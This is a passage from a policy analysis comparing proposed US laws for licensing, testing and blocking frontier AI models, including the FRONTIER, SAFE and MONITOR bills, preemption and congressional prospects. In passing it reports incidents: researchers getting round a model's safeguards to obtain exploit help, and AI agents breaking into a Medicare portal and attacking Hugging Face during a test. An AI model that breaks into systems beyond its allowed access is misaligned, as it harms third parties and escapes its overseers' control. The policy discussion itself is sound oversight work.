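The draft would also have made it harder to justify a restriction like the one on Anthropic in June. Roll Call reported that, according to Anthropic, officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws and show how to exploit them. That is evidence of a dangerous ability, but proving an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage would take considerably more.

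Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. The second claim is only partly convincing, because officials now have little power over releases inside the United States, and the ability to seek a court order blocking one would be a new power. But the claim would be right if judges took the draft's strict standard as a reason to limit the government's other powers.

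An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Anthropic would benefit from a high bar for blocking models, but it also had a fair reason to want a published standard, because two of its models had been restricted without one.

Senate negotiators were discussing a similar power in September, with fewer details settled. Their draft would let the government block certain models judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reported. A model could therefore be off the market during the challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep it available until the government won. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar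 insisted that developers work with government experts.

### FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR

Three stronger congressional texts appeared or returned in revised form by early December. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues found large differences among them in who does the testing and what a model has to achieve.

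Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would have independent organizations evaluate models but would set no binding federal safety standards. A company could release a model without achieving a passing score, but officials could intervene if they considered the model too dangerous. This approach suits a field in which tests are still unreliable. However, a company may not know in advance what would lead officials to block its model, and officials may find it harder to defend that decision in court without a standard to cite.

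The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would give the government a much larger role. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to the Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

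Testing a model before internal use would address harm that can occur before release, which a release license misses. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have asked why the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had access to the internet. Evaluators would also need strict rules for their own experiments, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

The SAFE draft would also regulate the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," or limit what they put into building a model. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in this group would grant such a power. A release license can keep a finished model off the market, but this provision could slow its development.

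Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. If one of Northlight's agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could seek compensation even if it was not Northlight's customer.

Whether SAFE would amount to licensing depends on who decides that a model meets the standards. If Northlight could decide this itself, it could launch unless the Secretary objected. If it had to wait for the evaluators to confirm the result, it would need their approval in practice. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

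Hashim and colleagues consider timing SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential term. Developers would release many new models in the meantime. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could shorten the wait by starting with incident reports and security rules, which need less preparation.

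### How an application under MONITOR would proceed

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Three months earlier, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress should require truly independent monitors within AI companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organizations for testing, but only MONITOR would require the government to approve an advanced model before a company could release it.

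Suppose MONITOR applied to Northlight's model, which finished training in early October. An application would go roughly like this:

1. Northlight gives an independent organization access to the model and its test results. The organization confirms that the model helps beginners with a step in producing a pathogen and checks whether the new safeguards prevent this.
2. On November 3 Northlight applies for approval, with the organization's findings as evidence.
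3. Officials examine the evidence. They can accept it, ask for more tests or better safeguards, or refuse.
4. Northlight releases the model if they approve it. Otherwise it has to improve the model, challenge the decision or give up the release.

Northlight had planned to launch on November 10. If officials took 60 days under MONITOR (an assumption for this example), they would decide on January 2, and the 53-day delay would cost about $380 million in sales. Under FRONTIER, Northlight could launch on schedule unless officials stopped it. If officials were too busy to read the evaluation, Northlight could still release the model under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR.

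If the law set a deadline and treated missing it as approval, as OpenAI's blueprint does, MONITOR would work more like a mandatory waiting period.

Northlight would probably be able to challenge a refusal even if the bill did not create a special appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, courts can overturn arbitrary decisions and order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay. But Northlight would usually have to stay off the market during the case, so a fast appeal would matter more under MONITOR than under a bill that lets companies release by default.

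Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would formalize the Trump administration's existing approach. That goes somewhat beyond the public evidence, which shows one clear case of a company waiting for officials' consent, but a statute would at least make the requirement public. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going further than licensing by immediately pausing the development of increasingly powerful AI.

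Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026, approval would come from an independent auditor instead of an official. NIST would write standards, and no covered model should be released until an audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This could reduce political pressure on individual decisions, but a company might look for the most lenient auditor, so the auditors would need close supervision.

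| Law or proposal | Strongest government power | Who evaluates the model? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Penalties for breaking reporting and framework rules | The company | The company can release |
| Great American AI Act draft | Penalties and injunctions | The company and licensed auditors | The company can release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Ban on deployment by a company that refuses testing | The Energy Department | The company can release if it has cooperated |
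| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown order | No general test before release | The model stays available |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Emergency authority | Licensed auditors, for the largest developers | The company can release |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order against an imminent catastrophe | Registered evaluators | The company can release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Order blocking a dangerous model | Independent organizations | The company can release |
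| SAFE AI Act draft | Order blocking a release, and limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the company | The company can release if it has met the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval | Independent organizations | The company has to wait |

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards. It also named a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override.

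Under that draft, a state could not have required a license to train a model, but it might still have been able to require one to release a model, since release is a form of deployment. Developers would surely have argued in court that such a rule also regulated development.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the proposal within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter." Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the proposal would turn the existing minimum protections into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised against passing the draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." Preemption in the original FRONTIER Act was narrower, covering three functions instead of development in general.

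Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following many different sets of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the original bill, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." For now, the different state rules are fairly easy to manage. California and New York use similar definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline.

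The argument for federal preemption would be stronger if states began to require approval. If California refused a model that Illinois had approved, a developer might have to build a separate version or withhold the model everywhere. One large state could decide what Americans elsewhere could use. Preemption would prevent that, but if Congress passed a weak law and barred states from passing stronger ones, the public would be left with only reporting requirements.

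None of the three December texts would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. However, the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

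### Prospects in the next Congress

The bills of 2025 and 2026 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The original FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Schiff announced MONITOR only a month before the end of the session.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. That should help Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Schiff, all Democrats. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again. The change will weaken the position of Thune and Cruz, who led the Senate talks for the Republicans, but their support could still help a bill get the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster.

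SAFE was the only one of the three December texts with sponsors from both parties. Trahan was still talking with Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally joined it. Beyer was still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on SAFE, so its most ambitious provisions could easily change.

President Trump would then have to sign the bill. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that in June the White House was skeptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies. Trump's order that month rejected mandatory licensing as part of its voluntary program. The administration has since taken a firmer line with AI companies, and its September accord with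 them said it might make sense to put the companies' commitments into law.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged after the midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but still depended on Trump's signature. A law that required incident reports and outside audits, and included an emergency power to halt a model, would have the best chance of passing. Versions of these provisions already appear in bills with sponsors from both parties, and they overlap with what companies have promised. MONITOR's approval requirement is much less likely to pass while Trump is in office, unless another serious incident changes his mind or persuades enough Republicans to override a veto.
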